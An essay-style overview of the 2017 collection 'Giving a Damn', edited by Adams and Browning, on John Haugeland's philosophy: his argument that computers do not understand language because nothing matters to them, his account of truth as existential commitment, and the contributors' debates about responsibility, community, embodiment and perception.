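# "Giving a Damn: Essays in Dialogue with John Haugeland" (2017), edited by Zed Adams and Jacob Browning

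## The book and Haugeland's claim that computers do not care

*Giving a Damn: Essays in Dialogue with John Haugeland* collects eleven philosophical essays on the work of John Haugeland (1945–2010), an American philosopher who wrote about the mind, artificial intelligence and the German philosopher Martin Heidegger. Zed Adams and Jacob Browning edited the 373-page volume, which is dated 2017, although the hardback came out in December 2016, according to the MIT Press page for the book. The title comes from Haugeland's remark in his 1979 essay "Understanding Natural Language" that "the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn". He meant that only a being to whom things matter can understand language, and that nothing matters to computers. Over the next thirty years he applied this idea to the philosophy of science and the theory of truth, and most of the essays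 deal with this later work.

Haugeland took a first degree in physics and then finished a doctorate in philosophy at Berkeley in 1976. His mentor there was Hubert Dreyfus, a reader of Heidegger and an early critic of AI. Blattner's *In Memoriam, John Haugeland, 1945-2010* calls Dreyfus his "de facto doctoral advisor". Haugeland taught at the University of Pittsburgh from 1974 and moved to Chicago in 1999. According to the University of Chicago's *John Haugeland, scholar and former philosophy department chair, 1945-2010* (2010), he had a heart attack at a conference in his honour and died a month later, with a book on Heidegger's *Being and Time* two-thirds complete. Joseph Rouse, a contributor to *Giving a Damn*, published the manuscript in 2013 as part of *Dasein Disclosed*.

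Among the contributors, Adams, William Blattner, Danielle Macbeth and Rebecca Kukla (now Quill Kukla) wrote their dissertations with Haugeland. Browning wrote his at the New School for Social Research, on theories of perception from Kant to the present, as the Berggruen Institute's *Jacob Browning* records.

Haugeland's argument about computers relies on two terms. Intentionality is the property of being about something, which thoughts and sentences have. *Intentionality* (1987), an encyclopedia entry by the philosopher Daniel Dennett and Haugeland, defines it as "aboutness". A belief can be about icebergs, for example, but an iceberg is not about anything. GOFAI ("Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Intelligence") is Haugeland's name for AI built on explicit symbols and rules. He introduced it in *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea* (1985), his best-known book.

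Haugeland looked back on good old-fashioned AI (GOFAI) in *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, a 2006 interview with Pagondiotis for the Greek journal *Cogito*. Researchers in this tradition supposed that intelligence consists of a large stock of facts about the world and a flexible ability to reason from them. Logicians already manipulated symbols by explicit rules, and a computer can carry out any manipulation that a programmer can specify precisely. From the 1950s it therefore seemed plausible that a computer could think by manipulating symbols. The approach dominated AI for about a quarter of a century and spread to cognitive psychology and linguistics. By 1985 many younger researchers were leaving it for networks of simple connected units, which is why Haugeland called it old-fashioned.

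### Contents

*Giving a Damn* (Browning and Adams, 2017) groups its essays into four parts. The descriptions in the right-hand column draw on MIT Press's chapter abstracts and a review of the book. The table leaves out the subtitles of long titles.

| Part | Author and title | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | Zed Adams and Jacob Browning | Haugeland's thought as a whole |
| I. Heideggerian Themes | William Blattner, "Anonymity, Mineness, and Agent Specificity" | How people make social roles their own |
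| | Steven Crowell, "Competence over Being as Existing" | Selfhood as responsibility for norms |
| | Rebecca Kukla, "Ostension and Assertion" | Assertion as a social act of pointing something out |
| | Joseph Rouse, "Love and Death" | Love and "existential death" in Haugeland's account of understanding |
| II. Embodiment | Mark Lance, "Language Embodied and Embedded" | Meaning as part of practices in the world |
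| | Danielle Macbeth, "Being Minded" | The unity of a thinking subject and its world |
| III. Intentionality | Bennett W. Helm, "Truth, Objectivity, and Emotional Caring" | Commitment to truth as a joint undertaking |
| | Zed Adams and Chauncey Maher, "Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception" | Whether Tyler Burge's theory of perception leaves room for error |
| | John Kulvicki, "Recording and Representing, Analog and Digital" | How pictures and graphs differ from language |
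| IV. Two Dogmas of Rationalism | John Haugeland, "Two Dogmas of Rationalism" | Against reducing the world to facts and the mind to intellect |
| | John McDowell, "Rationalism without Dogmas" | A defence of an improved rationalism |
| | Mark Lance, "'Two Dogmas of Rationalism': A Second Encounter" | Objections on possibility and necessity |
| Appendix | John Haugeland, "The Transcendental Deduction of the Categories" | An outline of a central argument in Kant |

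Haugeland left "Two Dogmas of Rationalism" unfinished, and it had not appeared in print before. He drew up the outline of Kant with James Conant and McDowell.

### The argument of "Understanding Natural Language"

GOFAI was still the dominant approach when Haugeland published the essay in the *Journal of Philosophy*, and its programs handled ordinary English badly. He thought English was a good test of general intelligence because nobody can understand a text without understanding its topic, and a text can be about anything. The test is also easy to apply. Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI*, a set of lecture notes on the essay, cites his criterion that a candidate understands a text if the text enables it to answer the questions a competent person could answer after reading it.

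Haugeland organises the essay around holism, the idea that a reader can understand a part only through some larger whole. He describes four varieties, each with a different whole.

Holism of intentional interpretation concerns how an observer makes sense of behaviour. Suppose someone claims that an unfamiliar device is playing chess rather than emitting signals at random. *Haugeland's understanding* (Lemelin, 2025) sets out the three conditions that Haugeland places on this claim. The person making it must say how to identify the device's inputs and outputs, supply a reliable way of translating the outputs into chess moves, and then invite the sceptic to sit down and play. One output proves nothing on its own, because a move is legal or plausible only in the position that the previous moves have produced. A signal counts as a sensible queen move, for example, only if an earlier signal was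 a certain knight move and another a certain bishop move.

The same holds for people. In Lancaster's example, someone who lies down in the middle of the road may be tired, protesting against heavy lorries, or under the belief that they are a strip of asphalt. An observer can choose among these explanations only by assuming a good deal about the person's other beliefs. Haugeland calls this a "prior" holism because the interpreter relies on rules and a record of behaviour that are already in place. He introduces it mainly to distinguish it from the harder cases.

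The sentence "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet" illustrates common-sense holism. Grammatically, "it" could mean the bathtub. Readers take it to mean the raincoat because they know what people do with wet coats, and no dictionary or grammar contains that knowledge. Haugeland calls this holism "real-time" because each new sentence may require different knowledge from the reader.

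A program could store a great many such facts and still fail to find the one that matters. In the interview, Haugeland illustrates the difficulty with a sentence that Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an early researcher on machine translation, proposed in 1960: "The box was in the pen." A human translator knows that a box does not normally fit inside a fountain pen, and so thinks of a playpen. The program may have the sizes of boxes, playpens and fountain pens on file, but it has to work out that size is the relevant fact, and the number of combinations it might check explodes. If the previous sentence is about a missing microfilm, the box may be tiny and the pen could be a fountain pen after all. GOFAI researchers struggled with this for a generation, and Haugeland calls the results "never better than dismal". He did not claim to know of an argument that the problem was insoluble in principle. That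 restraint was wise, because Lemelin reports that ChatGPT parses the raincoat sentence without trouble.

Haugeland illustrates situation holism with a folk tale about a man called Khoja. Khoja sees the moon shining up at him from the bottom of a well, decides that it will be of no use to anyone there, and throws in a hook on a rope to fish it out. The hook catches on a rock. He pulls until it comes free, falls flat on his back, sees the moon in the sky and is proud of having put it back. To understand the story, a reader needs more than general knowledge of wells and hooks. The reader has to keep track of both what happens and what Khoja thinks is happening, and has to see that "it" means the moon in one sentence and the hook in another. Readers of mystery novels have to do the same on a larger scale, because the authors scatter ambiguous clues and only the whole plot determines which words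 needed careful handling.

Existential holism is the variety most important to the essay's argument, and Haugeland introduces it with stories whose point is easy to miss even though they are easy to follow. A friend of his kept a white rat that followed her around campus. One day a dog frightened it, and it ran so far up her trouser leg that any movement might have crushed it. She "very sheepishly" let down her jeans and pulled it out, to applause from passers-by. Someone translating this into German must choose among several words for "sheepish", which suggest that a person is simple, stupid or bashful. To choose correctly, the translator must see that the incident was embarrassing. Haugeland thinks embarrassment makes sense only to a being with a sense of itself that matters to it and that events can awkwardly compromise.

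In another story, a man named Ralph asks Lucifer how someone so brilliant and beautiful lost his place in heaven. Lucifer sits on a rock and has Ralph praise him for hours. Ralph gets bored and suggests taking turns, and Lucifer sighs that this was all he had said. He is passing off a cataclysmic betrayal as a small slip, and readers get the joke because they have been tempted to play down their own faults in the same way. Haugeland also retells Aesop's fable about a farmer whose son dies of a snakebite. The farmer cuts off the snake's tail in revenge, and the snake then bites the farm animals. When the farmer brings sweets and proposes that they call it even, the snake refuses, because the farmer will never forget his son and the snake will never forget its tail. A reader could list every event in the fable correctly and still not see why the snake is right.

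These stories require something different from the reader than the raincoat sentence or the Khoja tale does. One can at least imagine writing out the rules of chess, the relevant facts about coats, or the plot of a mystery, and giving them to a machine. In the story of the rat, the larger whole is the reader's own life, as something that can go well or badly for the reader. Haugeland writes that guilt, folly and self-respect can matter only to a being concerned with its own identity "as some sort of enduring whole", and that only such a being can read. He therefore locates existential holism "not even apparently in the text but manifestly in the reader", so more text would not supply what the reader brings.

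AI researchers usually replied to examples like these that literature could wait until machines had mastered plain English. Haugeland doubted that the two could be separated. He thought that ordinary conversation, outside a few narrow domains such as chess or airline reservations, was as full of pride, shame and loss as a fable.

Haugeland's conclusion about machines is more guarded than the slogan that computers do not care. He writes that machines "(at present)" lack any personality, and that "(on these grounds)" nothing can really matter to them. As stated, the claim is about the computers of 1979 and leaves open whether somebody could build a machine with a self.

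The weakest step is the inference from choosing the right German word to having a self. A translator who had never felt embarrassed might learn, by watching other people, when they feel it, and would then pick the word for "bashful" every time. This translator understands the story if understanding means answering questions as a competent reader would, but not by the standard of existential holism. No program of the 1970s came close to passing the first test, so Haugeland had little reason to separate the two. According to the Lancaster notes, the practical lesson of his argument is that engineers would have to give a computer a sense of self before it could speak a natural language. Language models have since made that prediction look doubtful, so the claim about what understanding consists in has to be defended without it.

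### Searle's Chinese room and the ability to take responsibility

A year after Haugeland's essay, the philosopher John Searle published the best-known argument that computers do not understand language. Searle imagined a GOFAI program for Chinese, with a store of common-sense knowledge, a set of rules for producing replies and a processor to follow them. If someone wrote the rules in English, Searle could follow them himself in place of the processor. He would produce fluent Chinese sentences without understanding them. He concluded that no such program understands anything, however well it performs.

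Haugeland agrees that Searle would not understand Chinese, but he tells Pagondiotis that this is "quite beside the point". The hope was that the whole system would understand, and nobody had suggested that the processor, which is only one part of it, would. A part's ignorance does not settle what the whole can do. In his view, GOFAI failed for other reasons. Its programs could not find the relevant facts and, more tellingly, he thought, its designers treated perception and skilled action as just ways to get symbols in and out, when human language depends on those skills throughout.

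So Searle and Haugeland reach similar conclusions about GOFAI for different reasons. Searle argues that even perfect performance would not be enough for a machine to understand. Haugeland is willing to count a complex system as a candidate for understanding, and then asks whether anything matters to it.

By 2006 Haugeland was putting that question in terms of responsibility. Pagondiotis asks him in what sense a computer follows rules, and he answers that in one sense even the moon follows a rule, by orbiting the earth in a certain way. He finds people and computers more interesting because they can act on an explicit rule they are given, though a person can also decline to. A computer may hold back one program because another has a higher priority, but it cannot refuse the program with the highest priority.

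Haugeland considers the objection that a person who refuses an order out of love or conscience is just obeying a higher-priority rule of their own. He calls this "absurd, and even vile". He says that distinguishing what one ought to do from what one is told to do is a matter of "standing up and deciding who one is", and he is "quite confident" that computational machines are incapable of it. This is a much stronger claim than the one he made in 1979, which he qualified with "at present", but the interview contains little argument for it. A description of conscience can be repugnant and still be true, and someone who thinks that human decisions also have a mechanical basis would want to know why machines are different.

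Haugeland also connects responsibility with intentionality. A sentence on a page has derivative intentionality, meaning it is about something only because of the people who wrote it or read it. He calls intentionality original when it is not derived from something else in this way, and he asks what makes that possible. His answer starts from error. If a claim could never be wrong about its object, calling it right would be empty, so there must be a difference between right and wrong that depends on the object itself.

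Haugeland's example is science. Scientists hold to laws that rule out some imaginable results, and then run experiments that could produce those results. Astrologers take no such risk, so their claims don't carry comparable weight. Testing laws this way works only if scientists care when theory and observation conflict and try to resolve the conflict. If they can't, even after great effort, they have a deeper responsibility to be ready to give up the whole theory. Haugeland calls this kind of resolve existential commitment. Caring therefore has a different role here than it had in 1979. Scientists have to care about being wrong, whereas a reader needs a sense of embarrassment to understand the story about the rat.

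### The editors' introduction and the book's reception

Adams and Browning treat these two uses of caring as parts of one philosophy. Kraatz's German review, *Giving a Damn* (2017), lists the five themes under which they arrange Haugeland's work: holism, sociality, embodiment, truth and commitment. Each theme gets a short section with a guide to the main texts. Caring joins these themes because it sorts situations by what is relevant to us, shapes our dealings with other people, and is part of each person's sense of who they are. The editors also connect it with the body and learned skills, in keeping with Haugeland's opposition to any picture of the mind as an inner realm cut off from the world.

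Adams and Browning think the main philosophical problem lies in Haugeland's account of truth. If truth and understanding depend on human social practices, how can they be about a world that is independent of what people take it to be? Kumar (2018), reviewing the book, summarises the introduction's answer on Haugeland's behalf. Truth emerges within practices that people commit themselves to maintaining, and that they must abandon if they fail to do so. The world still constrains truth because phenomena can violate the expectations those practices create. The introduction ends with a much broader claim than the one about computers, that truth, love, morality and art exist "only because we give a damn".

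The 1979 stories of the raincoat and the rat support, at most, the claim that a reader without a self cannot understand some texts. They do not show that physics would be impossible without people who stake something on it. Haugeland bases that claim on the account of risk and error in his later work, and a reader could accept either claim and reject the other. The editors' grouping is still useful because it explains why a philosopher who began with chess programs spent his last years on *Being and Time*. They say they want people to read him as more than "a significant figure in cognitive science and philosophy of mind" of his period, because his work is still relevant to present concerns about the mind.

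Both reviewers were favourable. Kraatz calls the introduction outstanding and suitable as a general guide to Haugeland's thought. He praises the contributors for balancing interpretation of Haugeland with ideas of their own, and singles out the essays by Blattner, Crowell and Haugeland himself. His one real reservation is that McDowell's reply focuses more on Haugeland's labels than on his arguments. Kumar, writing in the *Journal of the History of Philosophy*, calls the introduction "helpful" and the volume "highly recommended" for historians of philosophy interested in epistemology, mind, science or Heidegger.

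## Whether truth depends on individual commitment or on a community

Haugeland's account of truth grew out of a difficulty in his early reading of Heidegger. "Heidegger on Being a Person" had explained norms, the standards for whether an act or claim is correct, through conformity. Members of a community imitate their neighbours and suppress deviation, and the resulting customs determine the right way to treat a thing. A chess bishop is a bishop because players treat it as one, and Haugeland said much the same of marriage and General Motors. Electrons and cells are harder to explain this way, because if custom determined what a cell is, a community that agreed about cells could never be wrong about them.

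In *Beholdenness to entities and the concept of 'Dasein'*, McManus traces Haugeland's later work to his fear that a community's understanding of things might be "mere fantasy", with nothing in the things themselves to correct it. The philosopher Cristina Lafont raises a similar problem for Heidegger. If people always approach things through some prior understanding, they cannot step outside that understanding to check it.

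According to Toribio (2008), in *Normativity*, Haugeland argued that neither biological nor social norms can provide a foundation for telling the truth. An animal's eyes may work as they evolved to and still mislead it, and a person can repeat what everyone else says and still be mistaken. Both kinds of norm lack what Haugeland called beholdenness, which means that claims answer to the things they are about and can turn out wrong because of how those things are.

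### How an impossible result tests a theory

Haugeland starts from the skills people need to take part in a practice. Jackman's *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* quotes his distinction between mundane and constitutive skills. In chess, mundane skills let a player recognise and move the pieces, tell a diagonal from a straight line and notice that the king is in check. Constitutive skills let the player tell whether what happens on the board meets the standards that make the game chess. A player needs only mundane skills to see that a bishop has moved along a row, but needs a constitutive skill to see that no bishop can move that way.

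In science, laws serve as the rules. The laws of physics establish what mass, force and energy are by specifying how they must relate to one another, so these laws also limit how the results of different experiments can fit together.

Lemelin gives the example of a biologist studying cell division, who has to attend both to her observations and to her discipline's norms about what is possible. He does not describe a conflict between the two, but one could arise. Suppose that, according to the accepted theory, a skin cell always copies all its DNA before it divides, so that each daughter cell receives a full set. The biologist measures the DNA in some newly divided skin cells and finds half the expected amount. This measurement would be unremarkable if the theory did not rule it out.

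She first suspects her own work. The stain may have faded, or cells that normally halve their DNA, such as those that become sperm, may have contaminated the sample. Haugeland calls for "careful and persistent double-checking" at this stage, and she uses the community's norms of proper procedure to decide what to check. If she gets the same result again, she can improve her skills, perhaps by filming single cells and measuring their DNA with a second method. The theory implies that both methods should give the same result. If both show half the DNA, experimental error becomes less likely.

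She would then suspect the theory. She might restrict the rule about copying and allow that some skin cells divide without it. But she would have to explain how a cell survives with half its DNA, and that explanation would rule out other results, which she could look for. If no revision makes the observations fit together, her remaining option is to give up this way of understanding cells altogether.

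At each step she could also take an easier way out by dismissing the measurement as noise or loosening the theory until it excludes nothing. The existential commitment she has freely undertaken stops her. *Truth, Objectivity, and Emotional Caring* (Helm 2017) describes this commitment as insisting that one's understanding make sense of the phenomena, and so being prepared to change or abandon that understanding when the phenomena seem impossible. A biologist who drops the theory at the first odd result never learns whether the stain was at fault. But if she would never drop it, she is no longer treating the cells as possible evidence against it.

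The commitment is existential because the biologist's understanding of cells is bound up with her understanding of herself. Lemelin mentions her goals, her self-esteem and her ability to make a life with other people. Haugeland writes more strongly that "my self-understanding literally incorporates an understanding of the being of other entities". If her theory fails, she loses a way of being a biologist as well as her beliefs.

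### Heidegger on death and Kuhn on revolutions

Haugeland found the model for this commitment in the second half of Heidegger's *Being and Time* (1927). The first half describes everyday life, in which people mostly do what "one" does. The second turns to death, guilt, conscience and resoluteness. In his essay for the volume, Blattner credits Haugeland with the "breakthrough insight" that guilt and conscience make possible what the first half describes.

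Heidegger's subject is Dasein, his word for the kind of being that humans have, in which their own existence is an issue for them. Most commentators apply the word to individual people, but Haugeland, who described his reading as "approximately, me against everybody else", applied it to living ways of understanding things, such as a science or a language. People embody these ways of understanding in how they live.

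This allows Haugeland to say that a science can die. Scientists can correct a factual mistake and carry on. But if their understanding of what they are studying collapses, so do their methods of discovering facts about it, and they cannot carry on as before. Haugeland takes this kind of breakdown to be what Heidegger means by death. To be resolute is to live by an understanding while accepting that it could fail in this way.

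Haugeland had once described self-criticism as sorting out conflicts among a person's current social roles, with no higher standard to appeal to. He later reversed this view, writing that authenticity, which he translated as "ownedness", "cannot be understood in social-normative terms at all". A whole set of public roles might rest on an understanding that does not work, and someone has to take responsibility for finding out whether it does.

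The comparison with science draws on Thomas Kuhn, who argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that scientists normally solve puzzles within a shared framework. When every attempt to explain some results fails, they lose confidence in the framework and eventually adopt another. Haugeland concluded from Kuhn's work that a framework fails because of what scientists discover while using it. This is nearly the opposite of what many readers concluded, which was that Kuhn had made the choice between frameworks arbitrary.

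McManus doubts that this explains progress. The particle tracks in a cloud chamber image mean nothing to someone who does not already accept a great deal of physics. If an image undermined that physics, it would also undermine its own standing as evidence, so it is hard to see how it could guide scientists towards a better theory. Haugeland seems to have felt the difficulty. In a 2007 essay he called it "a difficult and vexing problem" to say how the things Newtonian physics describes relate to those Einstein's physics describes. McManus adds that if the old understanding never worked, it is unclear whether the investigations based on it ever showed anything, including that it was wrong.

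The biologist's problem is less serious than this objection suggests. Her measurement relies on chemistry and optics that would still hold if the theory of cell division changed, so she and a rival could accept the same result. Astronomers before and after Copernicus could also use many of the same records of planetary positions. If scientific change is usually partial in this way, Haugeland can explain how evidence carries over from one theory to the next. But then the comparison with death looks exaggerated, because most of the scientist's world remains after the change.

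McManus also questions whether the view is Heidegger's. He finds little sign in *Being and Time* that experiments test our understanding of what things are, and he thinks Haugeland's brief attempt to extend the account from scientists to carpenters is not obviously compelling. On his reading, "Dasein" is a success word like "knowledge". A being counts as Dasein only if it already has a grasp of things, of the kind a carpenter has in using a hammer. Human beings may lack that grasp, but no Dasein's understanding could be entirely fantasy. This removes the threat that worried Haugeland, but it leaves McManus unable to make sense of two rival understandings of the same facts, which is when a scientist most needs to know which one to keep.

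### Blattner and Crowell on the first person

Even if the account holds only for science, it leaves open whose commitment makes truth possible. Haugeland thought that each person has to make this commitment individually, and Blattner and Crowell develop this part of his view.

Blattner begins with social roles, which are anonymous in that their requirements are the same for anyone who fills them. A school can specify how many hours a teacher must teach and how quickly to return homework. But Blattner says there is "something necessarily 'first-personal'" about living out a role. A teacher who makes the role their own goes beyond its strict requirements and puts their conception of who they are at risk. If the lessons keep failing, this teacher has to ask whether they are any good as a teacher, or should be one at all, even if they have worked the contracted hours.

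The same idea explains why people hide behind what everyone does. As Kraatz summarises the argument, people flee into anonymity because they always act within a space of norms. The excuse "I was only doing my job" makes sense only from someone who already has something to answer for. For Blattner, the first-personal element is inescapable, but other people still help to define a role such as teaching and can hold a teacher to account.

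Blattner's argument is convincing about roles but less so about truth. A person may have to put their self-conception at risk to be a biologist in the full sense, but a biologist can stake a whole career on a mistaken theory. The argument supports Haugeland only when combined with the earlier requirement that the theory exclude some results and that the biologist look for those results.

Crowell asks the more basic question of how a norm can have any hold on a person. *Variagenics*, an essay that discusses his work, quotes his broad definition of a norm as "anything that serves as a standard of success or failure of any kind", which covers manners as well as statutes and the rules of chess. An animal can conform to such standards, but Crowell thinks that only a human being can also act in light of them, treating them as standards that he or she might fail to meet.

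*Heidegger, Care, and Reason* gives the example of someone making a birdhouse. The norms of carpentry apply because this person is trying to be a carpenter. Someone who made exactly the same movements in order to be an artist, or a demolition expert, would have to meet different standards. Other people largely determine what those standards are. Nobody can try to be a father, for example, without some shared idea of what a good father does. But each person has to do the trying themselves, and an account that describes only social practices leaves out the person whose own existence is at issue, whom Crowell calls the "I myself".

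Haugeland ties responsibility to the commitments people make within particular ways of life, such as physics. Crowell, who acknowledges a deep debt to Haugeland, replies that responsibility must come before any such commitment. Suppose a student becomes responsible for getting physics right only by committing to physics. The student can keep or break that commitment, so it can bind only someone to whom success and failure already matter. In Crowell's words, "Dasein cannot be Dasein without being concerned with success or failure at being". Taking on a role gives this concern specific content but does not create it.

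This is the strongest argument in the volume for starting with the individual, because it does not require anyone to have an unusually heroic attitude to their work. A laboratory technician who repeats a test and wonders whether it was done properly already acts in the light of a norm. But the argument explains only how a person can be responsible to some standard, not why that standard should be the truth about cells rather than the approval of the head of the laboratory.

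### Kukla and Helm on the community

Kukla rejects the existential commitment in Haugeland's theory of truth as too individualistic. "Ostension and Assertion" starts instead with ostension and assertion, which people do together. Ostension is drawing someone's attention to a thing, for example by pointing at it, and assertion is saying that something is so. Both are second-personal, meaning that one person addresses them to another. Kukla describes ostension as a "complex, multifaceted set of social practices", because pointing works only if the other person can recognise the gesture, follow it and find what it picks out.

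People apply the concept of truth when they evaluate whether earlier acts of attention succeeded. If the biologist calls a colleague to the microscope and says "Look at that one", the colleague may see the dividing cell, a speck of dust or nothing. They can then discuss whether the biologist had picked out a cell, and calling her report true means saying that she had. Two people and a thing they can both attend to are enough for this, and the explanation does not rely on the biologist's private resolve.

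That omission is an advantage, because a careless observer with no commitment to biology can report truly that a cell has divided, and a resolute one can report falsely. Haugeland could answer that the careless observer borrows concepts from a practice whose standards other people uphold. That is a good answer, but in giving it he would concede much of what Kukla wants, because the observer's claim would depend on what a community does.

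Helm agrees that Haugeland was mistaken to treat existential commitment as fundamentally individual. He argues that an individual commitment cannot make sense of the public, shared nature of the objective world. He also complains that Haugeland never clearly explains what the commitment is. Kukla drops the нotion, but Helm reconstructs it as a form of caring that people undertake jointly.

He analyses this caring through the reactive attitudes, emotions such as resentment, gratitude, indignation, guilt and trust with which people respond to one another as responsible agents. These emotions form rational patterns that connect different people. Suppose the biologist quietly discards the cells that contradict her theory. A colleague who finds out may be indignant, and the biologist ought to feel guilty if she shares the community's concern for getting things right. If she reports the cells despite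 the trouble they cause her, she earns the colleague's trust. On this view, a laboratory where nobody felt anything in either case would not be committed to the truth about cells, however good its written procedures were.

Helm concludes that people are committed to one another as well as to a shared world. A person can *take* responsibility for a claim only because other people can *hold* them responsible for it.

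### Whether Helm answers Kukla

All four agree that people learn from others what counts as a good teacher or a sound experiment. They disagree about whether holding oneself responsible explains being held responsible by others, or the reverse. Crowell thinks being held responsible affects only someone who can already hold themselves to a standard, which is why scolding a cat does not make it guilty. Helm thinks being held responsible by others explains holding oneself responsible, and he can point out that children seem to learn guilt from the people who praise and blame them. This does not refute Crowell, because he is asking what responsibility consists in and could accept almost any account of how children acquire it. But it makes it less obvious that the "I myself" could exist before anyone else had made demands on it.

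Crowell and Helm explain how a person comes to be bound by a norm, while Kukla explains how a claim comes to be about a particular thing. These are separate questions, so one could accept both Crowell's account and Kukla's.

Helm answers the objection that Haugeland's commitment is too individualistic, because on Helm's account nobody could have the commitment alone. But he does not show that truth requires this commitment. Two biologists can look at the same cell, disagree, look again and settle the matter without resentment or guilt, and Kukla's account seems to cover everything they have done. Helm's best reply is that looking again matters to them only because each expects the other to care about the answer. If one of them wrote down whatever was convenient, the other would have grounds for complaint. Such caring is important because it sustains the practice of checking, but it does not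 explain how the biologists' words come to be about the cell. To explain that, Helm still needs something like Kukla's account of shared attention.

Helm's view also has trouble with a community that is sincerely wrong. Suppose every cell biologist accepts the rule about copying DNA and regards anyone who reports an exception as careless. They trust colleagues who confirm the rule and are indignant with the one who does not. Their emotions have the interpersonal pattern that Helm describes, and they believe they are defending the truth. The lone dissenter can reply that they are violating their own norm, because they care about getting cells right and have refused to look. That reply is fair only if the skin cells really do divide without copying their DNA, and the biologists' feelings about one another cannot settle whether they do. Helm therefore has to keep the part of Haugeland's account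 in which an impossible result can count against everyone at once, and somebody has to be willing to report that result before the others will listen.

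## How the world limits what we can think and say

In Haugeland's account of science, a result can show that a theory is wrong only if scientists let it. He describes this as a kind of restraint, in which being objective means not imposing one's will on things. Joseph Rouse and Mark Lance reply that people are too involved with things for this description to fit. Danielle Macbeth shows how Haugeland's own view of the mind leaves no gap between people and the world.

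### Rouse, Lance and Macbeth on mind and world

Haugeland claimed that love is the characteristic form of human understanding. Rouse connects this with Haugeland's reading of "death" in *Being and Time* as the collapse of a whole way of understanding things. According to Rouse, Haugeland thought that rival theories of intentionality describe only an "ersatz" or "lapsed" intentionality that falls short of even the most ordinary human dealings with things.

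An example of love going wrong helps explain why a chemist's attitude to a solvent might be called love. A father who has decided that his daughter will be a pianist may devote himself to her lessons for years without noticing that she hates the piano. He is committed, but not to her as she is. To love her, he has to stand by her and let her turn out differently from what he wanted. Similarly, Haugeland asks scientists to persist with a theory and still let the phenomena prove it wrong. Rouse finds the claims about love and death convincing and thinks each supports the other.

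Rouse disagrees with Haugeland about restraint because he thinks Haugeland underestimates how entangled people already are with the things they study. A biologist may observe cells that she grew in a dish, in a medium she mixed, from a line that other laboratories bred to survive there. If nobody had imposed their will on these cells, she would not have them to observe. Rouse also accuses Haugeland of scientism (giving natural science too much authority) and voluntarism (making objectivity depend on an act of will).

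Crowell defends Haugeland by citing Heidegger, who says that science tries to grasp things in their "basic unintelligibility", apart from their place in human life, and aims to give them "the first and last word". If so, the scientist is committed to accepting whatever the things turn out to be like, which is hardly wilful. Haugeland can also accept what Rouse says about the dish. The biologist decided how to grow the cells, but not how much DNA they would contain, and objectivity requires only that she not impose her will on that answer. She still needs judgement to tell preparing the cells from tampering with them, and she can't acquire it by standing back from the work.

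In "Language Embodied and Embedded", Lance rejects Haugeland's claim that we allow the world to constrain our practices, because "allow" suggests that a practice could be complete before we let the world constrain it. He thinks intentionality and truth instead require a "system of mutually interdependent subpractices, held together by incompatibility norms", which forbid people to accept certain things together.

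Suppose a carpenter putting up a shelf measures the alcove at 90 centimetres and the shelf at 89, but the shelf is too long to go in. She can't consistently accept both measurements and also accept that the shelf is too long. She has to find fault with the tape, the way she used it or the shape of the walls. If she blames the tape, she has to recheck everything she measured with it that morning. The shelf, the tape and the wall are already part of what she is doing, so her thinking doesn't need a separate step to connect it to the world.

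This explains how ordinary claims can go wrong without requiring heroic resolve from anyone. But the shelf jams whatever carpenters think, whereas the norm against accepting both measurements lasts only as long as people uphold it. A careless carpenter could sand the shelf until it fits and never question the tape. Haugeland could say that she has stopped letting the world constrain her. Lance could reply that if everyone in the trade did this, they would no longer be measuring anything. They would then disagree mostly about how to describe her failure, though Lance's description is better in one respect, because it doesn't suggest that she could have measured first and let the world constrain her afterwards.

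Macbeth takes up Haugeland's opposition to Descartes. In his essay *Mind Embodied and Embedded*, Haugeland complains that Descartes treated the mind as a separate domain whose thoughts are what they are "without essential regard to other entities". He thinks solipsism, the idea of a mind existing with nothing else in the universe, makes sense only on this assumption. He also thinks the assumption gave philosophers the problems of the external world and of other minds.

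Macbeth (2017), in *Being Minded*, attributes to Haugeland the view that subject and world form an "intelligible unity" that comes about through a process. She explains this using Aristotle's notions of a power and a form of life, and the early modern philosophers' distinction between living and lifeless things. Aristotle identifies a power by its exercise. Sight, for example, is the power to see, and nobody can explain it without mentioning visible things. If a mind is a power to know the world, it makes no sense to describe the mind fully and then ask whether it has a world to know. A child develops a mind by living among things, rather than starting with a finished mind and then making contact with them.

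Macbeth extends this to mathematics, even though mathematical thinking seems to need no world. She holds that all understanding, including mathematical understanding, comes from living in the world. This is plausible as an account of how people come to grasp numbers, since children learn to count by counting things. Its implications for mathematical truth are less clear, because the fact that there is no largest prime number does not seem to depend on what anyone has counted.

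### Perception and pictures

A perceptual experience can be wrong only if it represents things as being a certain way. This makes perception a less simple case of the world limiting the mind than it may seem, given that people cannot choose what they see. Adams and Maher, in *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception*, illustrate this with a man hunting for a scorpion in the Arizona desert. He swings his net at a plastic scorpion, sits down on a rock in frustration and feels a sharp pain when a real one stings him. His visual experience was inaccurate because it represented the plastic scorpion as real, whereas his pain was neither accurate nor inaccurate.

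The philosopher Tyler Burge tried to explain this difference in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010) by appealing to constancy mechanisms, the automatic processes that keep perceived size, shape or colour steady while the stimulation of the senses changes. A square table produces a different image on the retina from each side of the room, and a table of another shape could have produced any one of those images. The visual system settles on a single shape by relying on regularities in normal surroundings, where tables rarely change shape. Burge thinks that this process separates the object from its effects on the perceiver, and that this is enough to make an experience accurate or inaccurate. By this standard even frogs perceive, because they snap at small things and ignore large, distant things that produce equally small images.

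Adams and Maher compare these mechanisms with shivering, whose function is to indicate that a mammal's core temperature has dropped. Shivering can misfire too, but Burge does not count it as representing anything. His main reason is that vision responds to something outside the body and shivering to something inside it. Adams and Maher see no reason why distance should matter. Burge also says that constancy mechanisms distinguish appearance from reality, but Adams and Maher answer that the image on the retina is just as real as the table.

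Adams and Maher also argue that constancy mechanisms have at most derivative intentionality, because a system has original intentionality only if it can change its own behaviour when it is inaccurate. If someone says that a window should be shut, the window falls under a norm but can do nothing about it, whereas someone who thinks "I should shut my mouth" can correct himself. Constancy mechanisms misjudge size in predictable ways, even when working normally, and cannot correct themselves. Haugeland had similarly criticised earlier theories of perception for leaving no room for a perceptual state that is "functionally right but factually wrong".

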